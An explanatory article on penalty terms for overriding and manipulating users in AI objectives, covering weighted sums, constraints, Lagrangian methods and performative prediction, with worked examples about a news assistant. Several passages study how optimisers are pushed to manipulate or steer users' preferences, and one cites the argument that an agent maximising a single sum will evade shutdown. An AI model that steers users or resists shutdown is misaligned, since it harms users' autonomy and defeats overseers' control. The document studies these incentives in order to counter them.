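# Penalties for overriding and manipulating users in AI objectives, and whether they change what systems do

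## What is in a composite objective?

A composite objective is a single score that adds up several terms. Engineers use such scores to train and tune AI systems. A procedure called an optimiser adjusts the system step by step in whatever direction improves the total. One term usually tracks the system's main job, such as predicting what a person will click. The others penalise side effects. Some designers have added terms meant to protect the user, including a penalty for overriding the user's choice and another for manipulating the user.

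With both charges in place, and with lower totals counting as better, the score looks like this:

L = prediction loss + λo × override term + λm × manipulation term

L is the total. The prediction loss measures how far the system's predictions are from what happened. Each λ (lambda) is a penalty weight, a multiplier that sets how much prediction loss counts the same as one unit of the penalised quantity. The small o and m show whether the weight applies to overriding or manipulation. In words, the total equals the prediction loss, plus lambda-o times the amount of overriding, plus lambda-m times the amount of manipulation.

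### A news assistant

Suppose a news assistant on a phone predicts which article its user will choose when she opens the app. A wrong prediction raises the prediction loss. When she taps an article, the assistant may open it or replace it with one that it ranks higher, which raises the override term. Over weeks of use, the articles it shows her may also change what she likes to read. The manipulation term should track improper influence on her tastes.

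Suppose that over 100 visits the assistant guesses wrong 30 times, replaces 10 choices, and scores 4 on its designers' manipulation scale. With a weight λo of 0.5 on replacements and λm of 2 on manipulation, the total is 30 + 5 + 8 = 43. If the assistant stopped replacing choices and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 38. If λo were zero, replacements would add nothing to the total, so the override term would not push the optimiser to reduce them. A positive λo makes each replacement raise the total but still allows any number of them, whereas a constraint (a limit that a solution must meet) would forbid replacements above a set amount.

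The crudest prediction loss counts wrong guesses. In a common finer version, the assistant gives every article a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one she took. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1.

The app can log wrong guesses and replaced articles but not manipulation, so the formula uses a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. For manipulation, this is perhaps the distance between her tastes now and her tastes last year, or a rating from a second model. The override count is also a proxy, though less obviously. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) trained software copilots for two video games, Lunar Lander and *Super Mario Bros.*, and penalized the copilot for taking over from a simulated player. They call interventions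 a "reasonable proxy" for the user's experience, since fewer takeovers mean that more of the player's own actions take effect. That's plausible, but a player who is about to crash may be glad of a takeover, and it is counted like any other.

### Rewards are losses with the sign reversed

Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, so they subtracted the penalty from a reward instead of adding it to a loss. Their copilot received the game's ordinary reward, minus λ at every step where its action differed from the player's. Multiplying this expression by −1 gives a loss plus λ times the override term, and minimising that total is equivalent to maximising the original expression.

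Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its output or action in each situation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formulation, in which the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) informally defines an incentive for a behaviour as existing if the behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives in training, so the term implies nothing about the system's psychology.

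### Who overrides whom

"Override" has two meanings, and researchers penalize both. In a system override, the system replaces or blocks a choice the user made. The copilot's objective penalized this kind. In a user override, the user rejects, corrects or stops what the system did or proposed.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) penalized a robot arm for user overrides. The arm learned to insert pegs and route cables while a human operator watched, and the operator could take the controls whenever the arm seemed about to fail or do damage. Each takeover lowered the reward for the steps just before it. The last step received the full penalty, and the penalty was multiplied by ρ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step further back within a fixed window. For example, with a penalty of 1 and ρ at 0.5, the deductions are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The penalty shrank because it is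 less certain that earlier movements had anything to do with the takeover. Only the first few takeovers in each attempt were penalized, so that the penalties would not overwhelm the reward for finishing the task.

Both groups call the event they penalise an "intervention" and use the verb "override", but the machine intervenes in the games, while the human intervenes on the workbench.

The two penalties create different incentives. If the news assistant is penalized for system overrides, every swapped article adds to the penalty, whatever the user does afterwards, and the simplest way to reduce it is to open the article she tapped. If it is penalized for user overrides, the penalty applies whenever she closes the article it opened or presses "not interested". This gives the assistant an incentive to pick articles she will accept, but an equal incentive to make the button hard to find, if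 it controls the layout. It also receives no penalty for a swap she doesn't notice.

The term "overriding" can also cause confusion because *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) uses it for an agent that changes what a human wants, with manipulative advertising as a mild case. In the formula above, that belongs in the manipulation term.

### Training loss, reward, ranking formula

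A sum of this kind can sit in different parts of a system, and its position determines what a penalty can affect.

When the sum is a training loss, the optimiser computes it on examples and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The penalty shapes what the model learns, and changing the penalty's weight usually means retraining the model. When the sum is a reinforcement learning reward, it scores the results of the system's actions, so a penalty can apply to events that no existing dataset contains, such as an operator reaching for the controls.

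A ranking formula is applied later, when a product serves content. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the one behind Pinterest's home feed. For each request, the system retrieves about 2,000 candidate items. A trained model predicts several outcomes for each item, such as the chance of a click or of a save. The formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, and the items with the highest sums go to the top of the feed. Engineers can change the weights without retraining the model. A user-protecting penalty would be a negative weight in this formula, for example on the predicted chance that the user will regret reading an article. It would change which articles the user sees but not the model's predictions.

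Pinterest's staff used to set the weights through analysis and repeated live experiments, which often took weeks or months. Zhou and colleagues had a learned controller set two of them, for saves and for views of related items, by picking one of 49 weight pairs for each request. In a live test, the number of successful sessions, a core engagement measure at Pinterest, rose by 0.13%. Neither weight was a penalty. If one had been, rewarding the controller only for engagement would have pushed it toward the lowest available setting whenever the penalty reduced engagement.

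There is some evidence that where a value enters a system matters, even when the designers' trade-off stays the same. *Misaligned by Design* examines decisions where one kind of error is far worse than the other, such as missing a case of pneumonia rather than raising a false alarm. Developers often build that asymmetry into the training loss. In both applications it studies, it would have been better to train the model with a loss that ignored the asymmetry and adjust its predictions afterwards. Two applications are too few to establish a general rule, and neither involved a penalty for manipulation, but they count against assuming that a value belongs in the training loss because it is important.

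The positions can also nest. In the robot experiment, the takeover penalty is part of the reward. A separate network learns to estimate the total future reward of an action, and the arm's training loss includes the negative of that estimate. The same loss also includes a penalty for large corrections and the squared distance between the arm's correction and the one a human made, which is effectively a prediction loss. The penalty for a user override therefore reaches the policy through a learned estimate, and errors in that estimate distort it.

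### How far ahead the optimiser looks

A short-sighted optimiser scores the news assistant on the current visit alone, while a long-horizon optimiser scores it on a sum over many visits, which can make a worse result today worth accepting for better ones later. Reinforcement learning researchers often set how much future rewards count with a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied once for every step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0, only the current step counts, and with a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

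Zhou and colleagues set their discount factor to 0, reasoning that a choice of weights affects only the current request. This is more an assumption than a finding. The controller's inputs include the user's recent actions, which earlier feeds influenced.

Carroll and colleagues use small worked models to show that shortening a system's planning horizon can either encourage or prevent harmful influence. In one model, clickbait brings a higher immediate reward than honest recommendations but erodes the user's trust, so an optimiser that looks one step ahead always chooses it and one that looks further does not. In another, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the first such recommendation (a reward of −100) but, once converted, likes all the later ones (+100 each). Influencing him becomes worthwhile only at the third step, so a system that looks one step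 ahead leaves him alone. A longer horizon also allows kinds of influence that take many steps.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. Half of the recommenders maximised engagement alone. For the others, the researchers added two terms with equal weight: how engaging the same items would have been under the users' initial tastes, and how engaging they would have been under the tastes the users would have developed with random recommendations. Rewarding a recommender for staying near these reference points penalises it for moving users away from them.

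| Training objective | Optimisation | Engagement, by current tastes | Engagement, by initial tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Engagement only | Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| With penalty | Short-sighted | 6.20 | 3.61 |
| With penalty | Long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 |

With engagement as the only target, looking further ahead raised engagement but left users consuming things they would not have cared for earlier. With the penalty in place, the long-horizon system stayed closest to users' initial tastes. The longer horizon seems to have made the optimiser pursue whatever was in the objective more thoroughly, good or bad. The researchers chose a simulated environment in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they caution that real settings may differ. The measure in the last column was also one of the terms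 in the penalised systems' training objective. But because the users were simulated, the researchers could plot their preferences directly, and these stayed closer to their starting point under the penalised long-horizon system.

### Why designers added terms about the user

Recommender systems, the software that picks what people see next on a platform, began with narrower targets. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) trace the history in *Agentic AI*. In the mid-2000s these systems mostly aimed at relevance, and YouTube relied on the rate at which people clicked a video. Around 2011 and 2012 it moved to watch time and session length. One explanation is that YouTube wanted to promote better videos, since misleading titles and thumbnails win clicks but people tend to stay with a video they find worthwhile. The other is revenue, since longer sessions carry more advertising. Gamba and colleagues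 regard the two as compatible, and YouTube's announcement of the change partly supports them. *Why We Focus on Watch Time* criticizes the old design for rewarding videos that attracted clicks, and it also presents the change as a way to get people to spend more time on the site.

Watch time also proved to be a flawed measure. A YouTube director quoted by PPC Land gives the example of a viewer who sits through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes: "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable." A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauges by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube says that its surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and that only videos with four or five stars count towards "valued watchtime". Not every viewer fills out a survey on every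 video, so the company used the answers it does get to train a model that predicts responses for everyone. A term built on that model uses a predicted rating, and the rating is itself a proxy for satisfaction.

Such terms are still additions to an older main objective. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that most social media platforms still rank mainly by predicted engagement, and that some have begun to mix in other signals. In shared control, the motive for adding terms was somewhat different. An objective based only on the game score does not reward a copilot for intervening less. Tan and colleagues had in mind people who use assistive robots and want to do as much as possible themselves, and trainees who learn little if the software does the job for them.

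Whether the added terms accomplish much is disputed. Gamba and colleagues cite research reporting that YouTube designed some of its safety layers to limit their effect on watch time. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, found evidence consistent with what it calls an "algorithmic nudge reversal". The recommender kept learning after a well-being intervention, and that learning reversed the intervention's intended direction. The intervention concerned content and was not a penalty inside an objective, and the study measured engagement rather than well-being. Still, the worry with penalties is also that a system will keep optimising around them.

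Any penalty should be checked for whether the penalised number falls and whether the behaviour it stands for changes. The news assistant's override count would drop to zero if it stopped swapping articles. The count would also drop to zero if the assistant kept every article it would otherwise have swapped away off the list, but its user would then have less choice than before.

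## What does an optimiser do with a weighted sum?

A penalty weight works as an exchange rate between the penalised behaviour and prediction loss. At the news assistant's weight of 0.5 per replaced article, ten replacements add as much to the total as five wrong guesses. A policy that replaces ten articles and thereby avoids six wrong guesses has a lower total than one that replaces none, so the optimiser prefers it. The same goes for the manipulation term. Of two policies, the more manipulative one wins whenever

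reduction in prediction loss > λm × increase in manipulation

With a penalty, a system can still score higher by manipulating users if the gain in accuracy is large enough, whereas a constraint applies however large the gain. Raising λm amounts to a prohibition only once the penalty exceeds the largest gain in accuracy that manipulation could produce, and designers rarely know that figure when they set the weight. The value of λm is also meaningless without the scale used to score manipulation. If the designers scored it from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the same λm would be a hundred times as strict.

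### A compromise that no weight selects

Suppose that training can produce only three versions of the assistant. Policy A is the most accurate and the most manipulative, C is the least of both, and B lies between them. Ignoring overrides, their totals at three different weights are:

| Policy | Prediction loss | Manipulation | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
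| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.220 | 0.280 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.270 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.230 | 0.235 |

A has the lowest total when λ is 0.1 or 0.2, and C has the lowest when λ is 0.3. A and C tie where 0.10 + 0.60λ equals 0.22 + 0.05λ, at a λ of about 0.218. B beats A only when λ is above 0.267 and beats C only when λ is below 0.16, so B doesn't have the lowest total at any weight.

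B is still a reasonable policy, because it manipulates half as much as A and predicts better than C. Economists and engineers call an option Pareto optimal if no other option improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. All three policies are Pareto optimal, and together they form the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs. A designer who wanted a moderate compromise would pick B, and could get it by using a constraint. If manipulation must be at most 0.35, A is ruled out, and B beats C because B's prediction loss is lower.

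The switch from A to C is also abrupt. Raising λ from 0.21 to 0.22 cuts manipulation from 0.60 to 0.05. Engineers often run a penalty sweep, a set of otherwise identical training runs at different penalty weights, including zero. A sweep over 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would show no change, and they might conclude that the penalty does nothing. A sweep over 0, 0.5 and 1 would show a large drop in manipulation but would not reveal that a milder option exists.

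The reason is easier to see on a graph where each policy is a point, with manipulation on the horizontal axis and prediction loss on the vertical axis. Policies with equal totals lie on a straight sloping line, and λ sets the slope. Minimising the total means sliding that line towards the bottom-left corner as far as it can go while still touching a policy. At B's level of manipulation, the straight line from A to C passes through a loss of 0.165. B's loss is 0.18, so B sits slightly above that line, in a dent in the front, and at any λ the sliding line can move past B and still touch A or C. If B's loss were 0.15, B would lie below the line from A to C and have the lowest total at every λ between 0.167 and 0.28.

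### Convex trade-offs

Some trade-off curves are convex, with no dents. Suppose the designers could choose any level of manipulation m from 0 to 0.6, and the prediction loss were 0.1 + (0.6 − m)². Each equal cut in manipulation would then increase the loss by more than the one before. Adding λm to the loss and setting the derivative to zero gives m = 0.6 − λ/2, so the designers can reach any level in that range by adjusting λ. A λ of 0.2 gives a manipulation of 0.5, a λ of 0.6 gives 0.3, and a λ of 1.2 gives none. To keep manipulation at 0.35, they would need a λ of 0.5. That is the Lagrange multiplier for a limit of 0.35, the weight at which the optimiser stops at the limit without anyone imposing it.

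Minimising a weighted sum of losses with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal solution. If the individual losses are convex, every point on the Pareto front can also be reached with some set of weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) sets out both results.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025; since revised) shows how badly the reverse can fail without convexity. In its example, a policy is a single number x between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57). The loss is cos x, which falls from 1 to 0 as x grows, and the quantity to be limited is sin x, which rises from 0 to 1. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, so the solution is the largest x that the limit allows. With ε at 0.5, that is π/6 (about 0.52), and the loss is 0.87.

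A fixed weight c turns this into minimising cos x + c sin x. The second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative, so the graph is an arch and its lowest point is at one of its ends. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. The optimiser therefore chooses π/2, where the limited quantity is at its maximum, if c is below 1, and 0, where the loss is at its maximum, if c is above 1. At c = 1 the two ends tie. No fixed weight makes the optimiser choose a point between them. Even the Lagrange multiplier, which is about 0.58 when ε is 0.5, fails as a fixed weight, because it puts the correct answer at the top of the arch, where the total is highest.

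The example is artificial, and the losses of real neural networks may be easier to handle. *SURF* (2026) shows that a problem can look non-convex in the network's parameters and still have an underlying convex form, in which case varying the weights reaches the whole trade-off curve. But *CRAFT* (2026), a method for tuning prompts to score well and stay short, treats missing the middle of the curve as a practical failure and calls it "scalarization-collapse" (scalarization means combining several objectives into one number). Finding out which case applies is hard because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, checking for a dent near the limit requires knowing the curve there, which amounts to solving the constrained problem first.

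Dents in the front occur in very simple networks. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, trained a two-layer linear network to predict three torques (turning forces) from robot-arm data. The network had a single hidden unit, which all three tasks had to share. The researchers tried 100,000 random weightings of the three losses. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front, where the network did well on one or two tasks and badly on the rest, and left much of the balanced middle empty. Two optimisers that used more elaborate methods did find balanced solutions.

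Hu and colleagues also show that a wide enough network avoids the problem, because it can reach its best performance on every task at once. This probably doesn't apply to manipulation. Prediction tasks that share a network compete for its capacity, and a bigger network has enough for all of them. But if a policy gains accuracy by changing its users, extra capacity doesn't remove the conflict between accuracy and avoiding manipulation.

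### The search for a weight

Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and penalised active connections, aiming to have at most 50% of them active, to within one percentage point. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then narrowed the range and got 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, at a weight of 0.221. Reaching this one target took seven complete training runs, and the last result was still half a point over the limit, though within the tolerance.

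Overshooting the limit mattered less in this experiment than the experiment's use as an argument suggests. Ramirez and colleagues warn that overshooting reduces performance, but the network's training accuracy was above 99.9% at every weight they tried. The experiment does show that the result is hard to predict from the weight. A thousandfold increase in the weight cut the share of active connections by about 70%, and no one could tell from the number 0.221 that it would produce a share of one half.

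Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks together, had already defended plain weighted sums against specialised optimisers that rebalance the tasks during training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) added up the losses with equal weights and applied standard techniques against overfitting. None of the specialised methods it tested consistently did better, in either supervised or reinforcement learning. Xin and colleagues trained translation models from English into French and Chinese and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying a weight. The five specialised methods they tested all fell on the same trade-off curve as these fixed weightings, and some more than halved the speed of training.

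Hu and colleagues wrote partly in reply. They object to the explanation for these findings, and say they don't mean to refute the findings themselves. The theorem that weights can reach the whole front assumes convexity, which modern networks lack, so it can't explain the good results. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts both that weighted sums miss the dents in the front and that they perform about as well as the alternatives in practice. It identifies the effort of finding good weights as the main open problem.

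The defence offers less support for penalties that protect users than it seems to, because these experiments did not test whether a tuned sum meets a limit fixed in advance. They tested whether it gives as good a trade-off as a more complicated method, and it usually did. In translation experiments by Xin and colleagues, the choice of a coarse grid of learning rates (the size of each training step) moved results six to seven times as much as rerunning the same settings with new random seeds. In any penalty sweep, a difference between a penalised system and an unpenalised one may therefore come from uneven tuning.

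### Letting the weight adjust itself

Instead of guessing λ, engineers can state the limit and let λ move during training. After each step, the simplest version of this Lagrangian method sets

new λm = old λm + η × (manipulation − limit)

and replaces any negative result with zero. The step size η controls how fast the weight moves. While manipulation exceeds the limit, the weight rises and pushes harder against it. Once manipulation falls below the limit, the weight comes down and the optimiser can attend to accuracy again. An ordinary fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

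Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty weights with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training, on a small classification task with 400 data points. The classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed weights and as step sizes for the Lagrangian method. Fixed weights up to 1 left the average at 54% or lower, and the next value, 2.15, raised it to 75% but cut accuracy from 99.5% to 74%. The Lagrangian method met the target at 15 of the 20 step sizes, with an accuracy of 84%, and its weight settled at 1.83. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a fixed weight that worked. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a good fixed weight is hard to find than that some compromises can't be reached with any fixed weight.

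Dents also cause trouble for the adjusting weight. Suppose the three-policy example has a limit of 0.35, a step size of 0.1 and an optimiser that always picks the policy with the lowest current total. The weight starts at zero, so the optimiser picks A, which exceeds the limit by 0.25 and raises the weight by 0.025 per step. After nine steps the weight is 0.225, and the optimiser switches to C. C is 0.30 below the limit, so the weight drops to 0.195, and the optimiser switches back to A. It keeps switching between them and never settles on B. In the cosine example, the plain method likewise fails, either oscillating or getting stuck at one end.

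The usual remedy is to damp the updates. An equivalent approach, the augmented Lagrangian method, adds a further penalty that grows with the square of the violation. With damping, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer to the cosine example at every limit they tested. Penalising only manipulation above 0.35 is simpler and is enough for the three policies. B and C then incur no penalty and A is penalised for 0.25 units, so B scores highest at any weight above 0.32. Ramirez and colleagues criticise penalties on the whole quantity and exempt those that apply only above a limit.

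It is less certain how well these methods hold a limit in practice. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) trained a small network to fit noisy data with a curve that must never slope downwards, 100 times per method. They counted a run as a success only if the curve obeyed the rule at all 10,000 points they checked. A penalty on violations and the plain Lagrangian method each succeeded in 2 runs, and the augmented Lagrangian method in 73. They attribute the failures to the penalty's pull vanishing wherever the curve already obeys the rule, which lets later training steps break it again. Their own method, which uses a second network to maintain the pull, succeeded every time, as did a network whose design rules out downward slopes.

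The standard was strict, however. With no enforcement, the curve broke the rule at 24% of the points. The penalty cut that to 0.6%, and the plain Lagrangian method cut it to 2%. Both would be large improvements if the rule were a preference, but they would still fail a safety requirement.

Another option is to accept the switching between A and C as the answer. Over many steps, the optimiser chooses A about 55% of the time, and manipulation averages 0.35, exactly the limit. Prediction loss averages about 0.155, lower than B's. Hu and colleagues fill in dents this way by deliberately randomising between two models. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted combination of rewards produces the desired policy. Its method feeds the current multipliers to the policy as an extra input and keeps updating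 them while the policy runs, so the policy's behaviour can change with the multipliers.

If the system permanently assigned each user one policy, more than half of users would face manipulation of 0.60, but the average would still be within the limit. A limit on manipulation therefore has to specify whether it applies to each user, each visit or the whole population.

### Preferences and requirements

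Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements that nobody may trade away. Part of their argument is that constraints improve accountability, because outsiders can check a stated limit and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. In one of their examples, a language model must give no unsafe answers. Under a fixed penalty, it may give a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though nobody approved that trade.

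They also list arguments against constraints. Penalties fit into ordinary training code, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge. A system that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data, though penalties have the same weakness. They accept that a penalty may work better than a constraint when a proxy has no clear threshold.

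That last concession applies to most measures of manipulation. A limit of 0.35 is only as meaningful as the scale behind it, and the news assistant's designers would struggle to say why 0.35 is tolerable and 0.36 is not. Overrides are easier to limit, because "never replace an article she tapped" is a rule anyone can understand. A limit also gives the optimiser no reason to stay well below it. A fourth policy with a manipulation of 0.35 and a loss of 0.179 would beat B, which manipulates less and is almost as accurate. Designers can penalise all manipulation and also cap it.

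### Strict priorities

A lexicographic objective goes further than a large penalty. It ranks outcomes as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If manipulation comes first and prediction loss second, the optimiser chooses C over A and B because C manipulates least, and prediction loss matters only when there is a tie.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes placing obedience to shutdown instructions on an infinitely larger scale of value than the agent's task. An agent that maximises a single sum of values will evade a shutdown whenever finishing its task is worth more than obeying. Raising the value of obedience only raises how much the task must be worth before the agent does this. Mathematicians call the proposed scale non-Archimedean,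 meaning that no number of small units adds up to one large unit. The same idea could rank a developer's standing instructions above a user's requests, and it also underlies a proof about corrigibility, the property of accepting human correction.

The drawback of a strict priority is that any gain in the higher term, however small, outweighs any loss in the lower ones. A policy D with a manipulation of 0.049 and a prediction loss of 0.90 would be nearly useless as a predictor, but it would beat C, whose manipulation is 0.05. In a weighted sum, the weight on manipulation would have to exceed 680 to produce the same choice. If the gap in manipulation were a thousand times smaller, the weight would have to be a thousand times larger, so no finite weight can reproduce a strict priority in every case. Measurement noise adds to the problem, because two policies almost never get exactly the same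 estimated manipulation, and prediction loss affects the choice only when they do.

Making the top term a yes-or-no test avoids most of this. If the term depends only on whether manipulation is at most 0.35, B and C tie, and B wins on accuracy, as it did under the constraint. But if the designers set the limit at 0.04, which none of the original three policies meets, all three tie and the most manipulative one wins on accuracy.

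A yes-or-no term works better for shutdown than for manipulation, since a system either shuts down or keeps running. But the same problem arises if designers score the probability of shutting down, because even a tiny increase would outrank the entire task. Benavoli and colleagues' solution is also theoretical, and they acknowledge that such a preference would be hard to learn from data about people's choices.

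### Weighting during training or afterwards

In the three-policy example, the candidates were fixed. In practice, a weight in the training loss also affects what the model learns, and two applications in *Misaligned by Design*, by four economists, isolate that effect. In one, deep neural networks diagnosed conditions from chest X-rays, and in the other, models sorted a standard collection of everyday images. The economists assumed that errors on one class, such as pneumonia, were 99 times as bad as errors on any other class.

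They trained one group of models with a loss that counted those cases 99 times as heavily. They trained another group with an ordinary loss and adjusted the outputs afterwards, multiplying each class's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to one. With only two classes, this turns a 5% probability of pneumonia into 84%. They then judged both groups by the weighted loss that the first group had trained on.

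Plain training followed by the later adjustment gave a lower average weighted loss than weighted training in all seven comparisons. The loss was 0.749 against 0.805 for pneumonia, 0.024 against 0.033 for pictures of cats, and 0.159 against 0.188 for maple trees. In six of the seven comparisons, the worst of five adjusted runs beat the best of five weighted ones. The effect on the final classifications was smaller, and for two of the chest conditions there was none on average. Plain training without the adjustment did worse than weighted training, so the user's weights still have to be applied at some stage.

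*Misaligned by Design* explains that a loss function gives a model incentives both to learn what an image shows and to choose what to report. The 99-to-1 weighting gives the right incentive for choosing but weakens the incentive to learn. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the model's estimate of the probability of pneumonia improves from 20% to 50%. Under the ordinary logarithmic loss, this improvement lowers the loss by 0.92. Under the weighted loss, the best report is already 96% when the estimate is 20%, and it rises only to 99% when the estimate is 50%. The same improvement then lowers the loss by about 0.06, if the two weights average one. Over most of the range, the model gains little from telling a doubtful X-ray from a clear one. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't help, because engineers would offset the change with a smaller learning rate.

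The economists use the two jobs to model the network and do not claim that it works in two steps. They note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so weighted training might work better on very easy tasks. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

The study's weights multiply errors on particular cases, whereas a manipulation penalty adds a separate term. The study also leaves out systems that interact with people over time. Still, designers of a recommender with a separate ranking formula could follow its approach by training the click predictor without the penalty and applying the penalty only when ranking articles. A policy produced directly by reinforcement learning often has no calibrated probabilities to adjust after training, so the approach does not directly apply to it.

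## Why can rewarding accuracy lead a system to change its users?

Prediction loss can fall because the model learns the user better, or because the user becomes easier to predict. The loss is the same number either way. Suppose the news assistant's user chooses between politics and sport, and picks politics with probability 0.6. Under the logarithmic loss, the assistant does best by giving politics a probability of exactly 0.6, and its average loss per choice is then

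−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673

Unless the assistant has some clue to whether she will pick politics or sport on a given day, no model can get below 0.673 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the assistant steered her to pick politics with probability 0.9, the minimum would drop to 0.325 nats, a reduction of 0.348 nats per choice.

Learning her habits lowers the loss much less in this example. An assistant that had no information about her and gave each topic a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693 nats, so learning her habits perfectly lowers the loss by only 0.020 nats. After that, the assistant can lower it further only by changing her.

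In the composite objective, steering the user lowers the total loss whenever the manipulation penalty averages less than 0.348 nats per choice. How often the penalty applies therefore matters. If a 5-nat penalty applies only once, when the user's tastes shift, the gains in accuracy exceed it by the fifteenth choice for an optimiser that does not discount future visits.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't favour politics in particular. A user who picks politics with probability 0.1 has the same minimum loss, 0.325, as one who picks it with probability 0.9, so a strong habit either way lowers the loss. The average loss can also fall without anyone's tastes changing. If half the users pick politics with probability 0.6 and half with 0.9, the average is 0.499, and it falls to 0.325 if the first half stop using the app. A manipulation term that measures changes in each user's tastes would not detect this.

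### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning theory usually assumes that a model does not affect the data it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues drop that assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default, so it charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces. Two definitions follow:

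- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first one produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model back.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each rival judged on the data that the rival itself would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Applied to the news assistant, the forecast that the user will pick politics is 0.5 + θ, and the probability that she does is 0.5 + μ + εθ. Here μ is her own leaning and ε is how strongly the forecast influences her. The loss is the squared error. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), whereas the performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ at 0.1 and ε at 0.3, the results are:

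| Model | Forecast | Actual probability | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, trained before any influence | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.2340 |
| Stable model, after repeated retraining | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal model, chosen by looking ahead | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.2250 |

Plain retraining moves the user from 0.6 to 0.643, but it doesn't reward that shift. Each round compares models only on data that already exist, so a model's score doesn't include how it would later change the user. If the optimiser also accounts for that change, the optimal model forecasts her interest in politics at 0.75 when the true value is 0.675, because overstating her interest increases it and makes her more predictable. Retraining that model on the data it produced would bring the forecast back down.

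The gap between the two models is small here. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under conditions that include a strongly convex loss and data that respond only moderately to the model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split performative risk into a part for learning and a part for steering:

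performative risk = loss on current data + (loss on the data the model produces − loss on current data)

A version of the assistant could forecast that the user will pick politics with probability 0.9 and, once in use, change the user until this is true. On today's data, where the user still picks politics with probability 0.6, its loss is 0.984. The honest model's loss is much lower, at 0.673, so training on past logs would not favor the steering version. After deployment, the steering version's loss falls to 0.325. The steering part of the sum is −0.659, which more than offsets the higher loss on today's data.

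A company can find a model that steers users without having a theory of them. Hardt and colleagues count A/B testing, in which a company tries versions on different groups of users and keeps the better one, among the methods that can select for steering. The test would have to run long enough for users' tastes to change, so a two-week trial could only pick up changes that happen within two weeks. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a more deliberate method, which involves building a model of how the data respond to the predictor and then choosing the predictor that does best against that model.

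Hardt and colleagues call a firm's ability to change people its performative power, and they prove that this power limits how much the firm can gain by looking ahead. In their simplified market, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none. If the news assistant's user can easily switch to an equally good app, steering her is worth less, whatever the penalty weight.

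### A test for incentives

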